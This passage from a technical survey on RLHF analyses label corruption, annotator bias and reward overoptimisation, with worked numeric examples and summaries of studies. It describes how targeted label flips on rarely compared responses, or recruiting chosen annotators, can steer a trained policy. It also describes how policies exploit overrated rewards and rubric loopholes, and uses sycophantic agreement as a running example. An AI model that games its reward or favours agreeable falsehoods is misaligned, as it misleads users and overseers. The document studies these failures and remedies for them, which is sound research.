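Hiring fewer specialists reverses the model's behaviour. An attacker would have to flip 20 of every 100 labels to do the same.

Whether this counts as corruption depends on what the developer meant to measure. If the developer wanted the views of a population that is 60% specialists, a pool that is 20% specialists is a biased sample, and one could treat it as a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped. The bounds for arbitrary flips would then apply, since their proofs do not depend on why labels differ, but to use them the developer would need to know how far the pool was from the intended mix. If the developer never chose a population, there is no intended dataset to compare with, so K has no definite value. It seems clearer to reserve "corruption" for labels that misreport a preference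 and to treat the mix of annotators as part of the objective. Under that definition, someone who recruits annotators to change the result can mount an attack with K = 0, which no limit on flips would rule out.

Uncorrupted labels can also mislead a reward model when different groups label different comparisons. Suppose specialists rate response C above B by 2 and A above B by 0.85, while beginners rate B above A by 2 and above C by 0.85. Both groups therefore prefer C to A by 1.15. If only specialists compare A with B and only beginners compare B with C, the reward model puts A above B by 0.85 and B above C by 0.85. It therefore ranks A above C by 1.70, even though both groups prefer C. Collecting more labels in the same way would not help, but assigning comparisons to annotators at random would restore C's lead over A.

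Even with random assignment, pooled labels understate strong preferences. Suppose 15% of users have a severe allergy and prefer a recipe with a warning 99% of the time, while the rest mildly dislike the warning and prefer it 40% of the time. The warning wins only 49% of labels, so the fitted reward gap between a recipe with the warning and one without it is −0.05. The average of the two groups' own reward gaps, weighted by group size, is +0.34. At β = 0.1, the policy includes the warning in 39% of responses under the first gap and 97% under the second. A developer could fit a separate reward for each group, but would still have to decide how to combine them. Xu treats a language model trained with several reward models as optimising one "effective reward", and shows that the policy's stability depends on how the language model internally combines the separate rewards.

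### When Bradley-Terry is the wrong form

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators' choices can be explained by giving each response a single score. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward, even though annotators have a clear preference in every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the best fit puts A 1.69 above C. The reward learned from uncorrupted labels therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to label.

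For tasks with many steps, the standard approach also assumes that people judge a segment of behaviour by the sum of its steps' rewards, and it applies Bradley-Terry to these totals. *Preference Transformer* (2023) argues that people react to critical moments, such as a robot falling over, so its model learns how much weight to give each moment. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, a simple network using the standard approach averaged 79.6 when a program produced the labels by adding up the benchmark reward, but 62.4 with human labels. The new model averaged 80.1 with the program's labels and 83.7 with human labels.

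One would expect this if the standard form fits people badly. However, almost all of the drop came from the two hopping datasets, where scores varied widely between runs. The two networks also differed in more than the preference formula.

A bad fit can also have other causes. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Trim-K, fitted Bradley-Terry rewards to labels that a program had generated from the true reward. The fitted rewards bunched towards the middle of the range, and policies based on them performed much worse than policies based on the true reward. The labels were uncorrupted but the comparisons were limited in number, so the experiment does not show how much of the bad fit came from misspecification and how much from limited data.

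### Different rewards that fit the same labels

Even a correct preference model can leave the reward undetermined. *Preference Transformer* used segments of 100 steps in all its experiments. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises each segment's total by 100 and leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

The extra reward can still change the best policy if the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose first that a robot earns 5 for delivering a parcel and every episode lasts 50 steps. Under the original reward, delivering earns 5 and wandering earns 0. With an extra 1 per step, delivering earns 55 and wandering earns 50, so delivering is still best. Now suppose the episode ends on delivery, which takes ten steps. The original rewards are still 5 and 0, but with the extra 1 per step, delivering earns 15 and wandering for all 50 steps earns 50, so wandering is best.

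If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every labelled comparison, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length can fit the labels equally well. The two rewards disagree on new prompts where a short response is more accurate than a longer one. The labels alone don't determine the clean-label reward, because the choice between equally good fits depends on details such as the starting weights or a penalty on their size.

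### Human labels that contradict a benchmark

Adroit is a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. In two datasets of the hand manipulating a pen, Yang, Hsu and colleagues found that human preference labels contradicted the benchmark's own reward 60% and 55% of the time. They call the labels "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance.

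Random flips are a poor explanation for the contradictions, because if chance reverses fewer than half of the labels, most should still agree with the benchmark. According to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), each pen dataset has only 100 labelled pairs. If the labels were coin tosses, at least 60 of 100 would contradict the benchmark about 3% of the time, and at least 55 would about 18% of the time. The observed contradiction rates are therefore roughly what we would expect if the labels were unrelated to the benchmark reward, with weak evidence of a negative relation in the first dataset.

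Labels without useful information should produce poor policies. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues flipped close to half the labels in a different simulated task, every preference-based method they tested got worse. But on the pen datasets, two methods trained on the human labels outscored two trained on the benchmark reward, even though that reward determined the scores. The two methods trained on human labels were DPPO, from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, and FB-PbRL, which Yang, Hsu and colleagues developed.

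| Method | Trained on | First pen dataset | Second pen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Human labels | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| FB-PbRL | Human labels | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| LiRE | Human labels | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| IQL | Benchmark reward | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| CQL | Benchmark reward | 44.2 | 42.4 |

The annotators may have seen something the benchmark reward misses. *Preference Transformer*, which released the pen labels, used experts and expected their labels to be clean. In other tasks, it found that people often disagreed with the benchmark reward, and it attributed this to context the reward missed. For example, the benchmark favoured a robot that was closer to its goal but lying upside down.

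Another possibility is that the labels had little effect. Policies trained on a fixed dataset can do well with a wrong reward by staying close to good recorded behaviour, an effect known as the survival instinct. Yang, Hsu and colleagues avoided other tasks from the same benchmark collection for this reason. Their settings for the pen tasks also include a term for imitating the recorded behaviour.

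Two simple experiments would help decide between these explanations. Retraining with shuffled labels would show whether the labels contributed anything. Asking new annotators to judge the same pairs would show whether people agree with one another, as they should if they share a standard that the benchmark lacks. Until then, the 60% and 55% figures measure how often two imperfect standards disagree, and we can't tell from them which standard is wrong.

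### A budget for systematic deviation

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage from annotators who deviate systematically from an ideal annotator. In each of n rounds, the learner compares its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and receives one label from each of M sources. The ideal annotator would prefer the learner's behaviour with some probability p*, while source j does so with probability p_j. The theory assumes that, for every source, the sum of |p_j − p*| over all rounds is at most ω.

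When the learner knows how actions lead to new states, the regret is at most about

d(√(n/M) + ω),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and regret is the total shortfall in the probability that the ideal annotator prefers the learner's behaviour. The method gives less weight to comparisons it is unsure about, much as Ni and Lai's does. Simply pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can lead to regret of about ω√n. With ω = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 1,000 instead of at most about 110 (taking d = 1).

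Because ω measures shifts in probability, it can capture a bias that a count of flips misses. But a constant bias adds to ω with every comparison. In the antibiotics example, an annotator who follows r* would prefer A 27% of the time, while real annotators prefer it 60% of the time, a deviation of 0.33 per comparison. Over 10,000 comparisons, ω is about 3,300. Using a hundred annotators reduces √(n/M) to 10 but leaves ω unchanged. Shi and colleagues prove that regret proportional to ω is unavoidable in the worst case, so the average loss is guaranteed to vanish only if the average deviation does.

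The theory also assumes that a single ideal annotator exists, that the formula linking rewards to choices is known, and that the sources' errors are independent for a given comparison. Legitimate differences in preference are left for future work, and the budget ω counts them as deviations from the ideal even when they cancel out across the pool. In the tax example, suppose the ideal is an even mix of specialists and beginners, which prefers the detailed explanation 55% of the time. Each specialist and each beginner deviates from this by 0.25, so ω grows by 0.25 per comparison even if the pool has exactly the right mix.

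The user must also supply an upper limit on ω, which the labels cannot provide, and the guarantee may fail if that limit is too low. To prove their lower bound, Shi and colleagues construct two worlds in which opposite actions are best but every source's labels are fair coin flips, so the data look the same in both.

### When moving away from the clean policy helps

If the clean policy is bad, changing the labels can improve the trained policy. In the antibiotics example, r* is 1 higher for a correction than for an agreeing response, so we can measure the policy's true value by how often it corrects the user. The table starts from 60 labels for agreeing and 40 for correcting, with β = 0.1.

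| Change to the labels | Agree–correct | Policy corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–40 | 1.7% |
| 10 flips towards agreeing | 70–30 | 0.02% |
| 30% flipped at random | 54–46 on average | 17% |
| 20 flips towards correcting | 40–60 | 98.3% |

Random flips help here because they shrink the reward gap and leave the policy closer to the reference policy, which corrects the user half the time. A defence that perfectly undid the flips would return the policy to correcting the user only 1.7% of the time. A developer who has only the labels cannot tell whether a given change is an improvement.

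### Bounding the misspecification

Mathematically, the guarantees need only one more term, which bounds the gap between the clean-label reward and r*. Suppose corruption and finite data together change no reward by more than 0.05, and someone shows that the clean-label reward is within 0.1 of r* on every response, after removing the constant for each prompt. The total error is then at most 0.15, and the policy loses at most twice that, 0.30, of true value if the model gives one response per prompt and training only maximises reward.

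Evidence for such a bound would have to come from outside the preference labels. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends testing for sycophancy by asking questions with known answers, varying the user's stated opinion, and scoring agreement and correctness separately. Suppose the correct answer's fitted lead is 0.9 when the user states no opinion and −0.4 when the user states a false one. If the user's opinion makes no difference to r*, the true lead is the same in both cases, so at least one of the fitted leads is wrong by 0.65 or more.

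Tests like this give a lower bound on misspecification, but a guarantee requires an upper bound. Establishing one would require checking every kind of response the trained policy might produce, including kinds that annotators never saw, or justifying the assumption that untested errors are no larger than tested ones. When annotators disagree, someone must also decide whose preferences count and how to weigh them, which no experiment can settle. An upper bound is easiest to obtain for tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check every answer, but for those tasks developers can train on the program's results instead of preference labels.

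## When optimisation reaches responses the labels did not cover

A reward model with a low average error can still badly overrate a rare response, even if every label is correct. Training then steers the policy towards that response.

### A rare response with too high a reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels scores two of them correctly and the third far too high.

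| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.4999 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | −5 | 5 |

If developers collect 1,000 comparisons of responses from the reference policy, there is an 82% chance that C never appears. If C is absent, the reward model estimates its reward from features that C shares with other responses. A test set of the same size and source would probably not contain C either. The error on C is 10, but the average error under the reference policy is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001.

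To see what training does with this error, write the learned reward as r̃ = r* + e. The closed-form policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) · exp(e(x, y)/β).

The first two factors give the policy that training on the true reward would produce. The third multiplies the probability of each response by exp(e/β), before rescaling, so the largest boost goes to the response the reward model overrates most. For C at β = 0.5, this factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. If the reward model had underrated C by 10 instead, the average error would be the same but the policy would lose nothing, because a policy trained on r* avoids C anyway.

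| β | How often the policy picks C | Learned reward | True reward | True reward after training on r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.30 | −1.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 5.00 | −5.00 | 0.98 |

The learned reward increases with each row of the table, but the true reward rises at first and then falls sharply. At β = 0.5, the trained policy is much worse than the reference policy.

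The bound based on the largest error still holds. Subtracting 5 from every learned reward leaves the policy unchanged and reduces the largest error δ to 5, so a policy that only maximises learned reward can lose at most 2δ = 10 in true reward. That policy always picks C and loses 6. No policy could lose more than 6 here, so the bound of 10 doesn't narrow the range of possible losses.

The actual loss at β = 0.5 is 2.02, about a thousand times the bound of 0.002 that the same formula gives with the average error. The average error gives a valid bound only when multiplied by the coverage coefficients, which measure how much more often a response appears in a policy's output than in the labelled data. The trained policy's coefficient is about 3,400, and the resulting bound is 3.4.

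A cleverer way of using the same reward model cannot remove this dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a different team from the one that removed votes from leaderboards, measure the error by its average square under the reference policy, ε_r². They measure coverage by C̄(π), the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π produces. For any method that relies on the learned reward and the reference policy, and any achievable coverage level C̄ of at least 16, they prove that some case exists in which the method falls short of a policy with that coverage or less by at least

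¼ · √(C̄ · ε_r²).

With ε_r² = 0.01, as in the example, and C̄ = 1,600, the shortfall is at least 1.

### How true reward changes with optimisation

Researchers call the decline in true reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is the true objective in this setup, so the labels carry no bias. The trained models' errors come from limited data and their smaller size.

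Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n selection: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

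Larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Purely random errors would not produce this decline. If the error e is independent of the true reward r* and both are normally distributed, true reward rises with learned reward at the rate Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(e)). With equal variances, half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, however strongly the policy is optimised. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but beyond some length, making them longer no longer helps.

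The same problem occurs in DPO, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls as d grows than they are for any particular formula.

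In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the reward model to select among them. They recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

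This peak grew roughly in line with √log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log n only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, √log n explained 99.2% of the variation between the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log n and 57% for n. More labels therefore brought sharply diminishing returns, though the results barely distinguish √log n from log n. The researchers also used the gold model to locate the peaks, so a developer without access to the true reward would probably do worse.

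They either picked the best response from the sample or reweighted the sample using the closed-form solution, and did not train a policy. A sample of 8,192 responses would not include a response as rare as C 44% of the time, but training that changes the policy's weights might still make it common.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They didn't need a gold model because the correct answers are known. As N increased, accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the learned reward of the chosen answers kept rising.

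### When the penalty is strong enough

In the three-response example, the trained policy's odds of producing C rather than A are

(0.0001/0.5) · exp((5 − 1)/β).

The two responses become equally likely at β = 4/ln(5,000), or about 0.47. More generally, the penalty keeps an overrated response uncommon as long as its lead in learned reward is well below β times the log of how many times rarer it is under the reference policy. Developers can calculate how rare a given response is, but to choose a safe β in advance, they also need to know how badly the reward model might overrate unlabelled responses.

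The penalty works much better if errors are independent of the true reward. The factors exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β) can then be averaged separately, provided both averages are finite, and the policy has exactly the same average true reward as if it had been trained on r* with the same β. The errors only move it further from the reference policy. In the example, the error is far from independent because it falls entirely on the worst response.

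Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how the KL penalty can fail when extreme errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−st) for every s > 0. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, there is a policy whose average learned reward is above that level and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below that limit.

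The proof works by moving a little probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose the probability that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to 0.001% also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, either change would add about 10 to the average reward and about 10 to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, moving probability onto rarer and more extreme rewards can achieve the same gain in average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

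The result applies to a language model when the reward depends only on the finished text, even if errors depend on the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy earns almost the same true reward as the reference policy. The huge learned reward is then nearly all error. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

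The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalising constant Z(x) in the closed form is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both learned reward and KL divergence without limit, which might still raise true reward. They expect little or no gain in true reward if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a fixed level.

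They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat, the scores from Starling 7B-alpha looked approximately normal. A search for high-scoring text found a response with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The paper gives the gain as 0.026, which does not follow from its figures. This is some evidence against heavy tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

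A finite set of texts has a highest reward, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem describes what happens when their range is wide enough to look heavy-tailed. Developers can prevent the extreme case by capping the reward, which makes a safe β possible, but they still have to find that β. In the three-response example, the rewards lie between −5 and 5, and the policy still collapsed at β = 0.5.

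The penalty also has to measure distance from the policy that supplied the labelled responses. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward but doesn't keep it near those responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty on Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With a well-tuned KL penalty, policies stayed close to the reference policy. With an entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model quickly overoptimised, whatever the size of the bonus.

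### A few flips on a rare response

Suppose the developers in the three-response example collect 10,000 comparisons. C appears in two of them, once against A and once against B, and annotators reject it both times. Thousands of other comparisons fix the rewards of A and B near 1 and 0. To keep C's reward finite, the developers add a small penalty of 0.005 times the squared distance between C's reward and the average reward, 0.5.

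The fitted reward for C is then −3.5. If someone flips both labels, it becomes 4.5. Flipping two labels between A and B would change their reward gap by about 0.002.

| β | How often the policy picks C after the flips | True reward, clean labels | True reward, two labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.98 | −4.98 |

The flips corrupt 0.02% of the dataset. At β = 1 they hardly affect the policy's behaviour, but at β = 0.25 they determine it. Random flips are much less likely to cause this, because a 1% flip rate reverses both labels only once in 10,000 cases. But one flip is enough for a response that appears in only one comparison, as most responses in text datasets do. The features these responses share with others give them some protection.

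The experiments described so far do not isolate this effect. Aouad and colleagues ran a version in which 33.6% of labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak reward still grew roughly with √log n. But the flips followed the Bradley-Terry model, so most fell on pairs that the gold model scored similarly, and they did not vary how often annotators had compared the affected responses. Wu's best-of-64 test flipped labels at random. In their attack, Wu and colleagues concentrated flips on one response and then trained a policy that favoured it, but their reported results compare flip rates, not levels of coverage or optimisation.

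A direct test would flip the same number of labels on either frequently or rarely compared responses, train policies at several values of β, and score them with a gold reward. If the example generalises, the two sets of flips would have similar effects at large β and very different effects at small β.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to have annotators compare responses that the trained policy produces. At β = 0.5, the policy in the original example picks C 34% of the time. Of 100 new pairs of its responses, about 45 would contain C and either A or B. Annotators who follow r* would reject C in more than 99% of those comparisons, so one round of labelling would remove the overestimate.

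Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the average gold reward turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the average stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences.

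Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, but that also gave it up to four times as much data. Training on only the newest labels kept the amount of data constant and still prevented the collapse, which is better evidence that the source of the responses matters. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, policies that had badly overoptimised rarely recovered.

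Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final reward. At the distance where the reward from a single round peaks, using four rounds instead would multiply the gain by about 2.4. This prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy and that a and b stay constant. Wolf and colleagues' results do not test it, because their most reliable method restarts the policy every round.

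Fresh labels correct the reward model only if the annotators' judgements of the new responses match r*. If annotators prefer an agreeable falsehood to a correction, another round of labelling reinforces the mistake. An attacker who can flip the new labels can also preserve an overestimate that honest annotators would have removed.

New labels are also expensive, so developers may look for good examples elsewhere. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation to reward models that cannot tell excellent responses from very good ones. The initial policy seldom produces such responses. Stronger models can supply examples, but a reward model trained naively on them may misjudge the responses of the policy being trained. The researchers instead use rubrics, written criteria for judging a response, and report much less overoptimisation.

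Rubrics can fail the same way a learned reward can. *CARE* (2026) notes that a rubric may contain loopholes or fail to penalise a new kind of bad response, and proposes updating rubrics during training as policies exploit them. Whoever updates the rubric still has to recognise that a high-scoring response is bad.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Huang and colleagues' version of pessimism penalises C̄(π), the average probability ratio, instead of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer chooses the policy that maximises

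E[r̃(x, y)] − (λ/2) · C̄(π).

The average reward error on a policy's own responses is at most √(C̄(π) · ε_r²), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and this is at most (λ/2) · C̄(π) + ε_r²/(2λ) for any positive λ. The true reward of every policy is therefore at least its penalised score minus ε_r²/(2λ). Comparing the chosen policy with any other policy π† shows that it loses at most

λ · C̄(π†) + ε_r²/λ.

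With the best choice of λ, this becomes 2√(C̄(π†) · ε_r²), which is only eight times the unavoidable loss in the lower bound. As with Mandal and colleagues' pessimistic method, the data need not cover the policy that training finds.

The penalty also changes how quickly an overestimate takes hold. The solution gives each response the probability

π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r̃(x, y) − t)/λ,

where t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with learned reward, not exponentially. In the original example, λ = 0.08 gives A a probability of 99.5% and C only 0.5%, and the true reward is 0.97. A KL-penalised policy that suppressed B as strongly would pick C almost every time.

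Huang and colleagues implement this kind of penalty by generating many responses and randomly accepting or rejecting them. On GSM8K, accuracy did not fall as the number of candidates grew. The developer does not need to know which responses the reward model overrates, but does need an estimate of ε_r, which measures distance from r*, to choose λ well. Labels on responses drawn from the reference policy can help estimate ε_r only if they reflect r*. An average can also easily miss a response that appears once in 10,000 samples.

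Pessimism can also come from the reward model. In their theory, Aouad and colleagues use a reward that equals the expected true reward given the labels, so a response that nobody compared receives the average. With a learned reward of 0.5 for C, the policy at β = 0.5 would pick C less than 0.01% of the time. Stronger optimisation of such a reward never lowers expected true reward. But to calculate this reward, a developer needs a correct prior distribution for r* and a correct model of how the labels depend on r*.

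### Reward ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. If three models give C rewards of 5, −2 and −4, the average is about −0.3 and the minimum is −4, and either would prevent the collapse at β = 0.5. An ensemble requires no new information about r*, but it helps only if the models make different errors. If all three learned to score longer answers higher and C is long, they might all give it a reward of 5.

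Wolf and colleagues combined the scores of reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores was no better than using only the latest model. Taking the average or the minimum worked much better with 160-million-parameter models, and performed nearly as well as one model trained on all the labels. Each model was trained on different responses, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ensembles whose members train on the same data.

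*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses how much true reward a policy loses by training on imperfect rewards, assuming that errors cancel on average across reward models. It leaves systematic bias to future work, and averaging more models does not reduce this bias.

An ensemble of reward models can limit the effect of corrupted labels if its members train on separate parts of the dataset and the policy's reward is their lowest score. Two flipped labels then affect at most two members, so with three or more members, the reward cannot exceed the lowest score from the unaffected ones. If all the members train on the same labels, they all learn from the same flipped ones. The drawback of splitting the dataset is that each member has less data.

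### Early stopping

In the original example, true reward peaks near β = 1, so a developer who starts with a large β and gradually lowers it would do best to stop there. The learned reward keeps rising as β falls further, so finding the peak requires measuring r* during training, for example with new human comparisons or problems with known answers. If these measurements share the biases of the training labels, the developer will stop at the wrong point.

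A KL penalty may have much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold reward it earned at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

A fixed limit on KL divergence avoids repeated measurements, but someone has to choose the limit. Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing it in proportion to the log of the number of comparisons. If the constant of proportionality is 1, ten times as many labels would raise the limit by only about 2.3. The right constant varies between settings. The three-response policy peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.14 and is worse than the reference policy at 2.7, while Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed at around 200. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, KL divergences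 that caused severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion.
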